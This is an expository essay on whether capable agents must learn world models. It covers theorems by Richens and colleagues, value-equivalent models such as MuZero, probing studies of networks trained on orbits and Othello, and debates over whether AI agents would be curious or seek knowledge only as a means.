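| True probability | Failure rate | Largest error at depth 50 | At depth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
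| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.0015 |

The agent in the second row may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy. If it can do even that at depth 1,000, its choices still reveal a fairly accurate model. In the third row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard while acting as if a one-in-a-thousand accident could never happen.

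### How either-or goals reveal probabilities

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on an outcome. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a gate 30% of the time. The robot must switch on a green or a red light, then pull the lever ten times. It achieves its goal if it chose green and the gate opens at most $k$ times, or if it chose red and the gate opens more than $k$ times. It can't control how often the gate opens, so the best it can do is choose the light that matches the likelier outcome.

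| $k$ | Chance that the gate opens at most $k$ times | Chance that it opens more than $k$ times | Better light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | red |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | green |

An outsider sets the robot this goal for each value of $k$ and looks only at which light it chooses first. The best policy switches from red to green at $k = 3$. That switch is optimal only if the gate opens on between about 26% and 36% of pulls, so the outsider learns roughly how reliable the lever is. With 100 pulls instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

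A robot with a 10% failure rate has to switch in the same place, because at every $k$ choosing the wrong light would give it much less than 90% of the best chance. With a 50% failure rate, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the outsider would learn less.

An agent needs a more accurate model to keep its failure rate low on deeper goals, because repetition magnifies the effect of small errors. Suppose the gate opens half the time, but the robot acts as if it opened 55% of the time. With ten pulls, its worst mistake is to choose red at $k = 5$, which gives it a 38% chance of success when green would have given it 62%. With 1,000 pulls, it will choose red at $k = 525$ and succeed about 5% of the time, when green would have succeeded about 95% of the time.

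### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random walks of between 500 and 10,000 steps, ten agents for each length, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average errors included these:

| Depth of the goals used | Agents trained on 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
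|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The better-trained agents could handle deeper goals, and their choices revealed a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues measured the greatest goal depth, $n$, that an agent could handle before its average failure rate passed 4%. The model's average error fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, as does the bound in the theorem. For any one agent, however, asking about goals deeper than 100 hardly helped. Such questions show more precisely what the agent's choices imply about the lever, but they can't correct the agent if it is wrong.

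Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard, but the method still worked. This suggests that the standard is stricter than necessary. However, the agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an outsider can, without looking inside the agent, recover a model that is known to be there. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

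### Why immediate goals need no model

The bound is useless at depth 1, where an agent has to achieve each goal with its very next action. If such an agent wants a gate open and has two levers, it needs to know which lever is more reliable, but not whether they work 30% and 20% of the time or 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about any single transition probability, so a better proof would not make the bound useful. For instance, in an environment where all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are.

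*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this to the problem with the good regulator theorem. A constant policy can be enough for immediate control, as it is for the neighbour with the umbrella, but it fails when an agent has to coordinate many steps.

### New goals and new environments

In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a related result about agents that face changes in their environment rather than in their goals. As *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises it, an agent that does nearly as well as possible across a family of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

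A causal model contains more than transition probabilities. Suppose a low barometer reading always comes with low air pressure. An agent in an unchanging world can pursue any goal successfully if it knows that the two go together and how each action affects them. But if somebody jams the barometer, the agent also needs to know that the pressure moves the needle, not the other way round. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

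Neither result shows that an agent must know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose each of two levers opens the gate half the time. A hidden mechanism might control both, so that on any given day either both would work or neither would, or the levers might be independent. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. But if the left lever has just failed, the right one would also have failed if they share a mechanism, whereas it would have had a 50% chance of working if they are independent. Nayebi proves that even perfect performance at goals like those in the gate example generally doesn't determine the answers to such questions.

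### Agents that choose at random or cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues left open whether their theorem holds if the agent chooses partly at random or can't observe the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the red and green lights would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing about the gate from its choices. Below that limit, the error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the bound is looser. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most three openings in ten pulls" covers 176 different sequences of results, but he needs only goals that cover two, such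 as "the gate opens three times in a row, or it stays shut ten times in a row".

The result extends to agents that can't see everything, and even to an agent that can't see anything. Such an agent can still achieve the goals in the proof by taking random actions, because there is no deadline and it will sooner or later reach the lever and pull it the required number of times. It needs knowledge only for its first choice, between red and green. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd and that the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. He adds that the result may fail if slow success counts for less. It does fail if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the hidden state of the world, because an agent that always sees the same thing can then do perfectly well without an accurate model.

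Nayebi's treatment of partial observation is closer to the situation of most real agents, since it judges agents on their predictions about what they will observe. He proves that the memory of an agent that performs well must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different predictions. But he argues that an outsider can't recover the hidden transition probabilities from good performance alone, because different hidden worlds can produce the same observations.

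He also limits the agent's average failure rate instead of its failure rate at every goal. A real agent can meet this requirement much more easily, but with an average failure rate of 1%, his bound allows an average error of about one percentage point, however deep the goals are. The agent could be very wrong about a few transitions and right about the rest.

### Knowing the world in patches

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that we should expect uneven knowledge of this kind. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions only by its goal and present state can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 100% at every depth. One reason is that small shortfalls multiply. An agent that does 99% as well as possible at a step it must repeat 500 times has less than 1% of the best possible chance of success. The theorem of Richens and colleagues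 guarantees an arbitrarily accurate model if $n$ is large enough, but no agent of this kind can meet the theorem's standard for every $n$.

Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends on that transition alone. When the agent passes, they can bound the error in its model more tightly than the general theorem does. In their experiment, the bound at depth 100 was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the earlier formula. Deciding whether the agent has passed requires the transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it, so the method checks an agent's knowledge in a setting the examiner already understands.

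An experiment in a maze with 625 cells illustrates the idea. When a key and a door were put at places where the agent had passed the test, it reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly direct route. When a pen and paper were put at places where it had failed, it often went round in circles. Its ignorance of those places did no harm as long as its goals didn't take it there.

### What is left of Brooks's case?

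The theorems show that a capable agent's policy contains information about the world. They don't show that the agent uses this information to plan, as Richens and colleagues make clear. An agent that only looked up the right action for every goal and history in a huge table would satisfy their theorem. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model. If Brooks is right only that agents can manage without *explicit* representations, these results don't contradict him. They also don't support the last line of Arbital's list, on separable world-models, because they don't consider efficiency.

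Poor performance doesn't show that an agent lacks an accurate model either, since an agent with an excellent model may fail because it plans badly. A poorly performing agent's behaviour is also a bad guide to what it knows, because, as Lu and colleagues prove, one can invent a false world in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

Brooks's advice works best when an agent can consult the world while it acts. A robot that follows a wall by touch can react to each bump without predicting the next one. The robot with the lever, however, has to choose a light before its first pull and gets no second attempt. If it could practise for a few hundred pulls beforehand, it could start out knowing nothing and still choose well. But it would have to remember the results in some form, so by the time it chose, it would have the information that the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues conclude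 that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They are right if they mean that such agents must learn how their world works, but it doesn't follow that designers have to build the model in. They cite growing evidence that agents trained without an explicit model learn an implicit one.

The theorems apply less directly to an agent like the paperclip-maker, which has a single terminal goal. All of them assume competence at a wide range of goals, or uncertainty about which goal will come next. A paperclip-maker would have many instrumental goals, such as finding ore, smelting it and keeping its machines running, and it couldn't foresee all of them. In that respect it resembles Wentworth's agent, which has to store information before it knows the game. But its work might never include a choice that depends on exactly how often a particular gate opens. If pulling the lever is the only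 way to reach the ore, it should pull the lever whatever the odds. As Nayebi observes, no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test. (The next section discusses models that keep only what matters for value.)

When an agent's goals depend on accurate knowledge, it has to acquire that knowledge. Richens and colleagues expect that in complex, open environments no amount of preparation will be enough, so a general agent will have to keep learning as it works, and will learn only as fast as it can interact with the world.

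## What can an agent's model of the world leave out?

An agent that has to learn how its world works can still ignore most of the detail. In the ore example, the paperclip-maker had three hypotheses: shallow volcanic ore (H1), deep ore (H2) and shallow ore from a river (H3). Each method of digging yields the same under H1 as under H3, so the machine can merge these two into one hypothesis, "shallow", with probability 0.6. Merging them changes neither the expected payoffs of the two methods nor the value of any test for depth. The origin test reads "volcano" two times in three if the ore is deep and, averaged over H1 and H3, two times in three if it is shallow. Its result therefore doesn't change the probability that the ore is shallow, so a machine with the merged model is right to ignore it.

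Suppose crystals then become so valuable that the machine would get more steel by digging for crystals and trading them. Its terminal goal is the same, but it now has the crystal-collector's payoffs, so the origin test is worth 10 crystals. In the merged model the test's results still look like noise, so the machine has no reason to run the test until it splits "shallow" in two again.

Two hypotheses can call for the same action and still be unsafe to merge. Suppose the river ore is thin, so the pit yields 65 under H3 instead of 100. The pit is still better than the shaft under both H1 and H3. But without evidence the shaft is now slightly better overall (72 against 69 for the pit), and a reading of "volcano" makes the pit better (76 against 72 for the shaft). The origin test is therefore now worth about 2.7 to the paperclip-maker. It helps the machine estimate how much it would gain by digging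 a pit if the ore is shallow, which it has to weigh against the chance that the ore is deep. The machine can be sure that merging two hypotheses is harmless only if the difference between its methods' payoffs is the same under both.

### Models that give the same values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for agents that plan many steps ahead. Such an agent needs to know how good it is to be in each state. A *value function* $v$ gives every state a number, usually the total reward the agent can expect from there on. The agent improves its estimates by using its model to look one step ahead. For a policy $\pi$, the updated value of state $s$ is

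$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward for the action that $\pi$ picks, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the agent repeats this update many times, it arrives at the true value of following the policy, provided that its model is right.

Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same updated values for every policy and every function in those sets.

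Suppose the paperclip-maker sends a truck down an icy track. The table compares the truth with two false models. (For simplicity, the trip itself earns nothing and later rewards count in full.)

| Model | Reaches smelter | Reaches wire mill | Ends in ditch | Value if smelter and mill are each worth 10 | Value if only the smelter is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 30% | 20% | 8 | 5 |
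| Model A | 80% | 0% | 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Model B | 50% | 20% | 30% | 7 | 5 |

If only the first value function matters, model A is as good as the truth. It confuses the wire mill with the smelter, but this does no harm when both are worth 10. If the second function matters too, model A is no longer adequate. The first function requires a model to give the ditch a 20% chance and the second requires it to give the smelter a 50% chance, and only the true model does both.

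Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, adding a policy or a value function can remove models from the class of adequate models but never add any. With all possible policies and functions, only the true model is left, or none if the agent can't represent the true one. They also give an upper limit on how much freedom remains. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a full description of the transitions has 1,900 free numbers. If the model has to be right for every policy and for ten value functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, at most 1,000 numbers are still free. With 20 such functions, no numbers are free.

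Value equivalence is a stricter condition than good decisions require. An agent using model B would value the truck's trip at 7 instead of 8, which would change its choice only if the alternative was worth between 7 and 8.

Researchers usually train a model to predict all transitions as well as possible, whatever the agent will use it for. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up on the same principle, this can lead to modelling irrelevant aspects of the environment. This matters most when the agent has limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues show that the best general predictor an agent can represent may give only approximate estimates of the values it needs, even when another model of the same size would give them exactly.

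The researchers compared the two kinds of training on simple tasks, including moving through four connected rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained for value equivalence usually led to better policies. In the first set of tests, the researchers supplied the value functions of randomly generated policies, which an agent would not normally have at the start, and the advantage was largest when the models had the least capacity. In the second set, they used functions drawn at random from those the agent could represent, and training for value equivalence still did better in most cases.

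MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, is the best-known program with a model of this kind. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance. Its model turns a summary of the position and a possible move into a summary of the next position. Training adjusts these summaries so that MuZero can predict rewards, the value of the position and which moves are worth considering. Training does not require the summaries to contain enough information to redraw the board. Grimm and colleagues conjecture, leaving out many details, that value equivalence explains the success of MuZero and several similar programs. Of the five programs they compare, only MuZero's model had to be right for both many policies and many functions, which they think may explain why it performed best.

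### How much detail should a limited agent learn?

Even the simplest value-equivalent model may be too large for an agent to store or learn. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) considers an agent that has to accept some loss and choose which details to leave out. Its example is an environment made of a very large number of smaller ones, all of which respond to each of the agent's actions. The first can give a reward of up to 1 at each step, the second up to 1/2, the third up to 1/3, and so on. An agent using a standard learning method would try to learn about all of them, because the method has no way to stop at the ones that matter most.

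Their alternative borrows from the theory of lossy compression, which deals with questions such as how small an image file can be if the picture may lose a little quality. Let $M$ be the true model, which the agent doesn't know, and let $\tilde M$ be a simplified one. The least information that $\tilde M$ must retain about $M$ is

$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \min_{\tilde M}\, I(M;\tilde M) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[d(M,\tilde M)\big] \le D,$$

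where $I$ is the number of bits $\tilde M$ provides about $M$, $d$ measures how far the two models differ in the values they give, and $D$ is the loss the agent will tolerate. Before each round of activity, the agent works out the best simplification given its present beliefs, and tries to learn that instead of the whole truth.

The agent can look for the simplest model that keeps the loss below some limit, or for the best model that fits its capacity. Suppose the paperclip-maker has room for one yes-or-no fact about the hill. It should record whether the ore is deep, not where shallow ore came from. If it can tolerate an expected loss of 20 compared with perfect information, it can record nothing and dig the pit.

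Arumugam and Van Roy prove limits on the agent's total regret for both uses. But their agent has to start with beliefs about the detailed model to decide what to leave out, and those beliefs may be too much for an agent with little capacity. Their example also shows that many small omissions can add up. If there are a million small environments, the first thousand account for only about 52% of the highest possible reward. If the rewards fell off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the first ten would account for about 94%. So a simplified model works well when a few facts matter much more than all the rest put together.

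### What a network trained on orbits learns

Training a network to predict sequences favours whatever reduces its prediction errors, even though the network has no goal like the paperclip-maker's. Researchers can therefore test whether such a network learns more about the world than its task requires.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict a planet's next position almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, which he described as ellipses. Isaac Newton's laws also explained the force that causes orbits, so they applied to many other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned anything like Newton's laws.

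The researchers trained the network further on a small sample of the true forces and tested its predictions for the rest. For our own solar system, they supplied the force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the others poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and used a program to find a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong, and some left out the planet's distance from the sun. When they gave the program predictions from a simple method that had access to the true positions, velocities and masses, it found Newton's law every time.

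The data may explain part of the failure. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so the paths contain almost no information about it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the further training. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, and the results were no better.

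Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. In its internal map, a circular orbit was a fuzzy cloud of points. Without accurate distances, the network had little chance of working out a force that depends on distance.

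They trained new networks on ordinary numbers instead of symbols, adding noise to make them more robust. They then tried to recover facts about the orbit from each network's internal activity using a simple linear formula. A score of 1 means perfect recovery.

| Past positions the network could use | Recovery of the ellipse's size and shape | Recovery of the force | Error in predicting the orbit |
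|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 | lower |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 | higher |

A network can learn something like Kepler's model or something like Newton's, depending on how much of the past it can use. The Keplerian network predicted orbits better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A network that only has to predict orbits can leave out the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian model would cope with situations very different from its training, but they don't test this. Their task was also easier than the original one, because the sun had the same pull in every system. The force therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the network didn't have to infer any masses.

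Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force task to three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from a solar system and the size of the force at ten of them, with no hint that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training data. The test covered only five solar systems, and language models have improved a great deal since 2025.

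### What a network trained on Othello learns

In the board game Othello, players take turns to place discs and flip their opponent's. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on lists of moves, without showing them the board, and all five learned to choose legal moves almost every time. The researchers then gave each board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 labelled examples, and checked how it labelled others. If a network relies on the board, it should give the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and often give different labels to different positions.

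The networks tended to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, a transformer, a widely used kind of network, scored 0.63 at distinguishing positions with different legal moves but only 0.46 at distinguishing positions with the same ones. The other four showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

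Other evidence suggests that such networks do represent the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises experiments in which researchers found a representation of the board inside a network and changed it, and the network's choice of moves changed too. But recovering the board from a network's activity can be less impressive than it looks. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out that one can predict part of the board just from who last played on each square, without working out any flips. After allowing for this, the paper finds the strongest evidence for a model of the board when researchers describe discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

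Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, help to reconcile these findings. They found that the network represented the squares that affected the next legal moves more accurately than the other squares, but it still represented the others better than chance. They traced the network's knowledge of these other squares to two effects of training. Information that is useless for the next move can help with a later one, and the network uses the same weights at every step, so it also tends to track what it learned for one move at other moves. A network can therefore learn more than its immediate task requires, though it represents the extra information less accurately.

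The extra knowledge can be useful for new tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to identify which player had more discs on the board. One that had first learned to predict moves had an incomplete model of the game, but it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

A model trained only to predict may also miss a distinction. According to *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), a network trained only to predict the next move in chess games can't distinguish an illegal move from a bad one. Good players make neither, so their games don't show the difference.

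### Should an agent keep its beliefs separate from its goals?

Arbital recommends a separable world-model only where it is efficient, in the last of its six lines on knowledge. Suppose a robot works in a warehouse with 100 junctions in a square grid, joined by 180 aisles. It could store a map, which is a separable model, and plan each route when it gets an order. Or it could store 9,900 habits, one for each combination of junction and destination, telling it which way to turn.

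With the map, the robot can plan a route to a new destination without learning anything new. If a fallen shelf blocks an aisle, the robot deletes it from the map and plans around it. With the habits, it may have to change dozens of entries, and it lacks the information it would need if someone asked it to avoid aisles where people are working.

If the robot only carries boxes from one corner to the opposite one, it doesn't need a map, because a list of 18 moves will get it there without planning. It could also use a map occasionally and save the routes it needs most often. So the case for a separable model depends on how often the agent's goals or surroundings change and how much time and effort planning takes.

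An agent can let its goals determine which facts it learns and still store those facts separately from its goals. Value equivalence is therefore compatible with a separable model, even though Grimm and colleagues object to building a model without considering its use. The robot might leave the colour of the shelves off its map because no order has ever depended on it, and still use the map for any destination. MuZero's model is harder to reuse because its summaries serve to predict success at one particular game. If the aim of chess became to lose, MuZero couldn't use its value predictions as they stood, but it might be able to reuse some of what it had learned about how pieces move.

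*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* recommends learning reusable knowledge about objects and the effects of actions, instead of a separate model for each task. This doesn't require a physically separate store of beliefs. A single network can learn to predict both what an agent will do in a situation and what will follow from an action. Its designers can then use it as a policy when they need the first prediction and as a world model when they need the second.

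### The risk of a lean model when a new goal arrives

An agent can safely leave something out of its model only while its goals stay within the range it prepared for. Suppose the paperclip-maker knows the result of the origin test and is deciding whether to keep a record of it. If there is a 5% chance that it will later want to dig the hill for crystals, the record is worth 5% of 10 crystals, or half a crystal. It should keep the record if storing it uses less than that. The record is worth less still if the agent could easily repeat the test later, but digging up the hill and smelting the ore may destroy the evidence it would need to do so.

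An agent can reduce this risk by planning with a simple model while keeping raw records it has no current use for. The paperclip-maker could store a soil sample without analysing it. This takes up space but little computation, and it lets the machine split a hypothesis into more specific ones later. However, the agent still has to choose which records to make, and it can work out how useful a record will be only for goals it can foresee.

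## Is seeking knowledge as a means the same as being curious?

An agent has *terminal curiosity* if it wants knowledge or novelty for its own sake. A paperclip-maker might store soil samples it has no present use for, as a curious collector would, but only because they might help it make paperclips one day. It would throw them out if it became sure that they wouldn't. Humans have a good deal of terminal curiosity, so it is easy to assume that any intelligent agent would have some too.

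### Exploring without getting bored

Yudkowsky argued against this assumption in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He describes human boredom as a preference for a steady supply of a certain kind of novelty. People would tire of playing the same video game level forever, though they don't tire of breathing or thinking. Evolution may have given us boredom because it led our ancestors to try new things as well as repeat what worked. We now want the novelty itself, much as people enjoy sex even when they use contraception.

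Every agent has to divide its efforts between looking for better options and using the best one it has found. Yudkowsky warns that an agent can do this without getting bored. He expects a paperclip-maker to put some of its resources into looking for better ways to gather materials and make paperclips, and the rest into using the best method it knows. At first the search takes up a large share. As improvements become harder to find, the machine searches less and makes more paperclips, in the same way, over and over.

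In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about curiosity. They are answering the view that a *superintelligence*, a machine far more intelligent than any human, will have human feelings because those feelings are useful. They agree that an agent that never investigated anything would do badly. If its only choices were to enjoy discovery or ignore the unknown, it would do well to make itself enjoy discovery. But it could instead calculate the value of information.

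One might object that some discoveries come from following a hunch. Somebody notices an odd patch of ground, digs for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that our sense of which oddities deserve a look evolved because looking at such things had often been useful. A machine could study past cases of successful curiosity and draw up a rule. For instance, it might always investigate a strange squawking noise, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging is easy. It could then improve the rule as it saw the results. (A later section considers what an agent can do about possibilities it has never thought of.)

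They also expect such a rule to work better than human curiosity, which is much older than science. The mathematics of lightning often bores students, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

A machine that already investigates whatever is worth investigating would gain nothing by learning to enjoy it, just as drivers would gain nothing from a drug that made opening car doors delightful. Telling the machine how happy it would be after the change wouldn't persuade it either. A machine whose only goal is to make titanium cubes can correctly predict that if it also pursued happiness, it would be glad of the change but would make fewer cubes. It would reject the change because fewer cubes is a worse outcome by its present goal.

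This argument is a stronger case against adding curiosity than for removing it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that started out curious might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. But an agent that values discovery for its own sake has as much reason to protect that value as the cube-maker has to protect its own. They allow for this in a footnote, expecting the change only in AIs that don't prefer to seek information in an emotional way. They also accept that language models may have acquired some instrumental strategies as terminal values, and that a system rewarded early on for random exploration might develop instincts of its own. So whether an AI is curious may depend largely on its training. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that any curiosity it had would not be much like ours.

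### How long would the exploring last?

In the comments on *In Praise of Boredom*, one reader argued that boredom is useful for nearly any goal. An agent searching a large, mostly unexplored range of possibilities does better if it avoids trying the same part repeatedly, as a bored person would. On this view, Yudkowsky's paperclip-maker stops exploring only because it has run out of possibilities worth trying. The same reader argued elsewhere that a machine spreading through the galaxy would need experiments on such a large scale that it would keep exploring for a very long time.

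Another critic has argued that new logical facts can help an agent deal with situations it didn't foresee. A paperclip-maker that might one day meet aliens has reason to solve mathematical problems, study history and play games that resemble the conflicts it might face. The critic thought one could write far more interesting books about such a machine's life than anyone has so far.

An example in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* shows that both sides could be right about the machine's behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It can find that cheesecake only by trying different kinds. It might use a whole galaxy to search for a million years, never eating the same kind twice, and then make the best one for the rest of time. The search uses a billionth of its resources, so it is worthwhile if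 it should improve the remaining cheesecake by just over one part in a billion. When an agent has that much to gain, even very unlikely improvements are worth investigating. The first million years would contain enormous variety, but almost all the cheesecake in the universe would still be identical.

The critics are therefore right that instrumental exploration could be long and varied, but they don't show that it would use more than a small share of the agent's resources, or that it would never end. It might continue indefinitely if the agent had rivals who kept changing their methods, because old answers would keep going out of date.

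They have a weaker case about motive. An agent would explore because exploring is useful, but that is no reason for it to want exploration for its own sake. Another reader asked whether one should also say that efficient machines experience hunger whenever they need to eat. The first critic replied that he meant only behaviour, such as breaking off a repetitive task, and that it didn't matter whether the machine felt anything. Yudkowsky had by then said that there is a convergent way to balance exploring against exploiting. The remaining dispute was over whether a future shaped by it would be worth anything by human standards.

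An agent's motive for seeking knowledge can be hard to tell from its behaviour. It may investigate something for a very long time without being curious, like Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. A better test would be to offer the agent a fact that it knows can't affect any of its other goals, in exchange for a small amount of a resource it could use for those goals. Only an agent that values knowledge for its own sake has a reason to accept.

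### Agents built to want knowledge

Some researchers have worked out how an agent would behave if knowledge were its only goal. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises rewards. Orseau's agent doesn't need a teacher to supply rewards, as AIXI does, because its goal is to explore its world as well as possible.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that knowledge-seeking agents don't have to balance exploring against exploiting, so they can concentrate on exploring. Orseau described another advantage in MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. An agent that can tamper with its own inputs could give itself the highest possible reward, but it can't fake knowledge, because it learns nothing new about the world from inputs it made up.

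The designer of such an agent has to decide what counts as knowledge. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare two versions. An *entropy-seeking* agent wants to see things it considered unlikely. If it gave an observation $e$ a probability of $\xi(e)$, averaged over all its hypotheses, then seeing $e$ is worth $-\log_2 \xi(e)$ bits to it. We can call this the agent's surprise. An *information-seeking* agent follows Lindley's rule and counts the bits it expects to learn about the hypotheses. In terms of surprise, that number is

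$$S - \sum_i P(H_i)\,S_i,$$

where $S$ is its average surprise at the result and $S_i$ is what its average surprise would be if it already knew that hypothesis $H_i$ was true. The sum is therefore the part of the surprise that comes from pure chance. If each hypothesis determines exactly what the agent will see, the sum is zero and the two agents want the same thing.

A curious agent and one that seeks knowledge as a means can want very different things when chance is involved. Suppose a screen on the paperclip-maker's hill randomly shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns. The table compares looking at this screen with two of the tests from the ore example.

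| Option | Average surprise (bits) | Information about the hill (bits) | Value (thousands of paperclips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the screen | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Origin test | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Depth test, right 80% of the time | 0.99 | 0.27 | 11.2 |

If each agent could choose only one option, the entropy-seeking agent would watch the screen, the information-seeking agent would run the origin test, and the paperclip-maker would run the depth test.

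In the interview with MIRI, Orseau acknowledged that his 2011 agent could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television for ever, which researchers now call the *noisy TV* problem. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, recreates the problem in a small grid. A square next to the agent's starting position produces random signals, each less likely than anything else the agent expects to find by exploring. Two kinds of entropy-seeking agent stopped exploring and watched the square incessantly, while an information-seeking agent ignored it.

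Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduced this information-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* to solve the problem. They show that it doesn't count noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. But an agent can dismiss a signal as noise only once it is fairly sure the signal has no pattern. Until then, watching the screen does provide information about whether there is one.

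### When a curiosity bonus helps

These ideal agents are mathematical models, and they would need far too much computation to run in full. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, designers often use a simpler method. They add a *curiosity bonus* to the reward $r$ that the program gets for its task, so that it learns to maximise

$$r + \beta b,$$

where $b$ measures how new or surprising an observation is and $\beta$ sets how much this counts. For example, $b$ might be the error in the program's prediction of what it would see next. A program with this bonus can get stuck in front of a noisy television, because its predictions of random signals never improve.

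A bonus can still help an agent that can't work out the value of information. In the earlier bet on whether two covered coins match, which has a prize of 1, a myopic agent won't pay for the first look. Suppose each look costs 0.01 and the agent gets a bonus of 0.02 for every bit it learns. It will now look at one coin for the bonus, and then at the other because that look lets it win the bet. Not counting the bonus, it ends up with 0.98 instead of the 0.5 it could expect from guessing.

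The same bonus makes the agent look at coins that have nothing to do with the bet. If there are 100 of these on the table, it will spend 1.00 on looking at them, about twice what the bonus helped it gain. An agent that could plan two looks ahead would do better without the bonus. So a bonus is most useful when an agent can't plan far ahead and most of what it could learn is relevant to its task.

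In *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, Peterson and Verstynen (2022) argue that animals should explore only to learn, and should treat learning and reward as separate, equally important goals. Their simulated animal compares the last reward it received with the amount it last learned, minus a small threshold, and pursues whichever is larger. The threshold, which they call boredom, stops the animal from watching noise or studying trivial details once it is learning almost nothing from them.

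They compared this rule with seven other ways of exploring in tasks where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. It did at least as well as the others, though usually only slightly better. It did much better in a task where rewards misleadingly declined for the first 20 steps and the other methods did little better than chance. An agent that judges an option by its early rewards will give up on it too soon, whereas a curious agent continues for as long as it is learning. The rule also depended much less on careful tuning than the other methods did.

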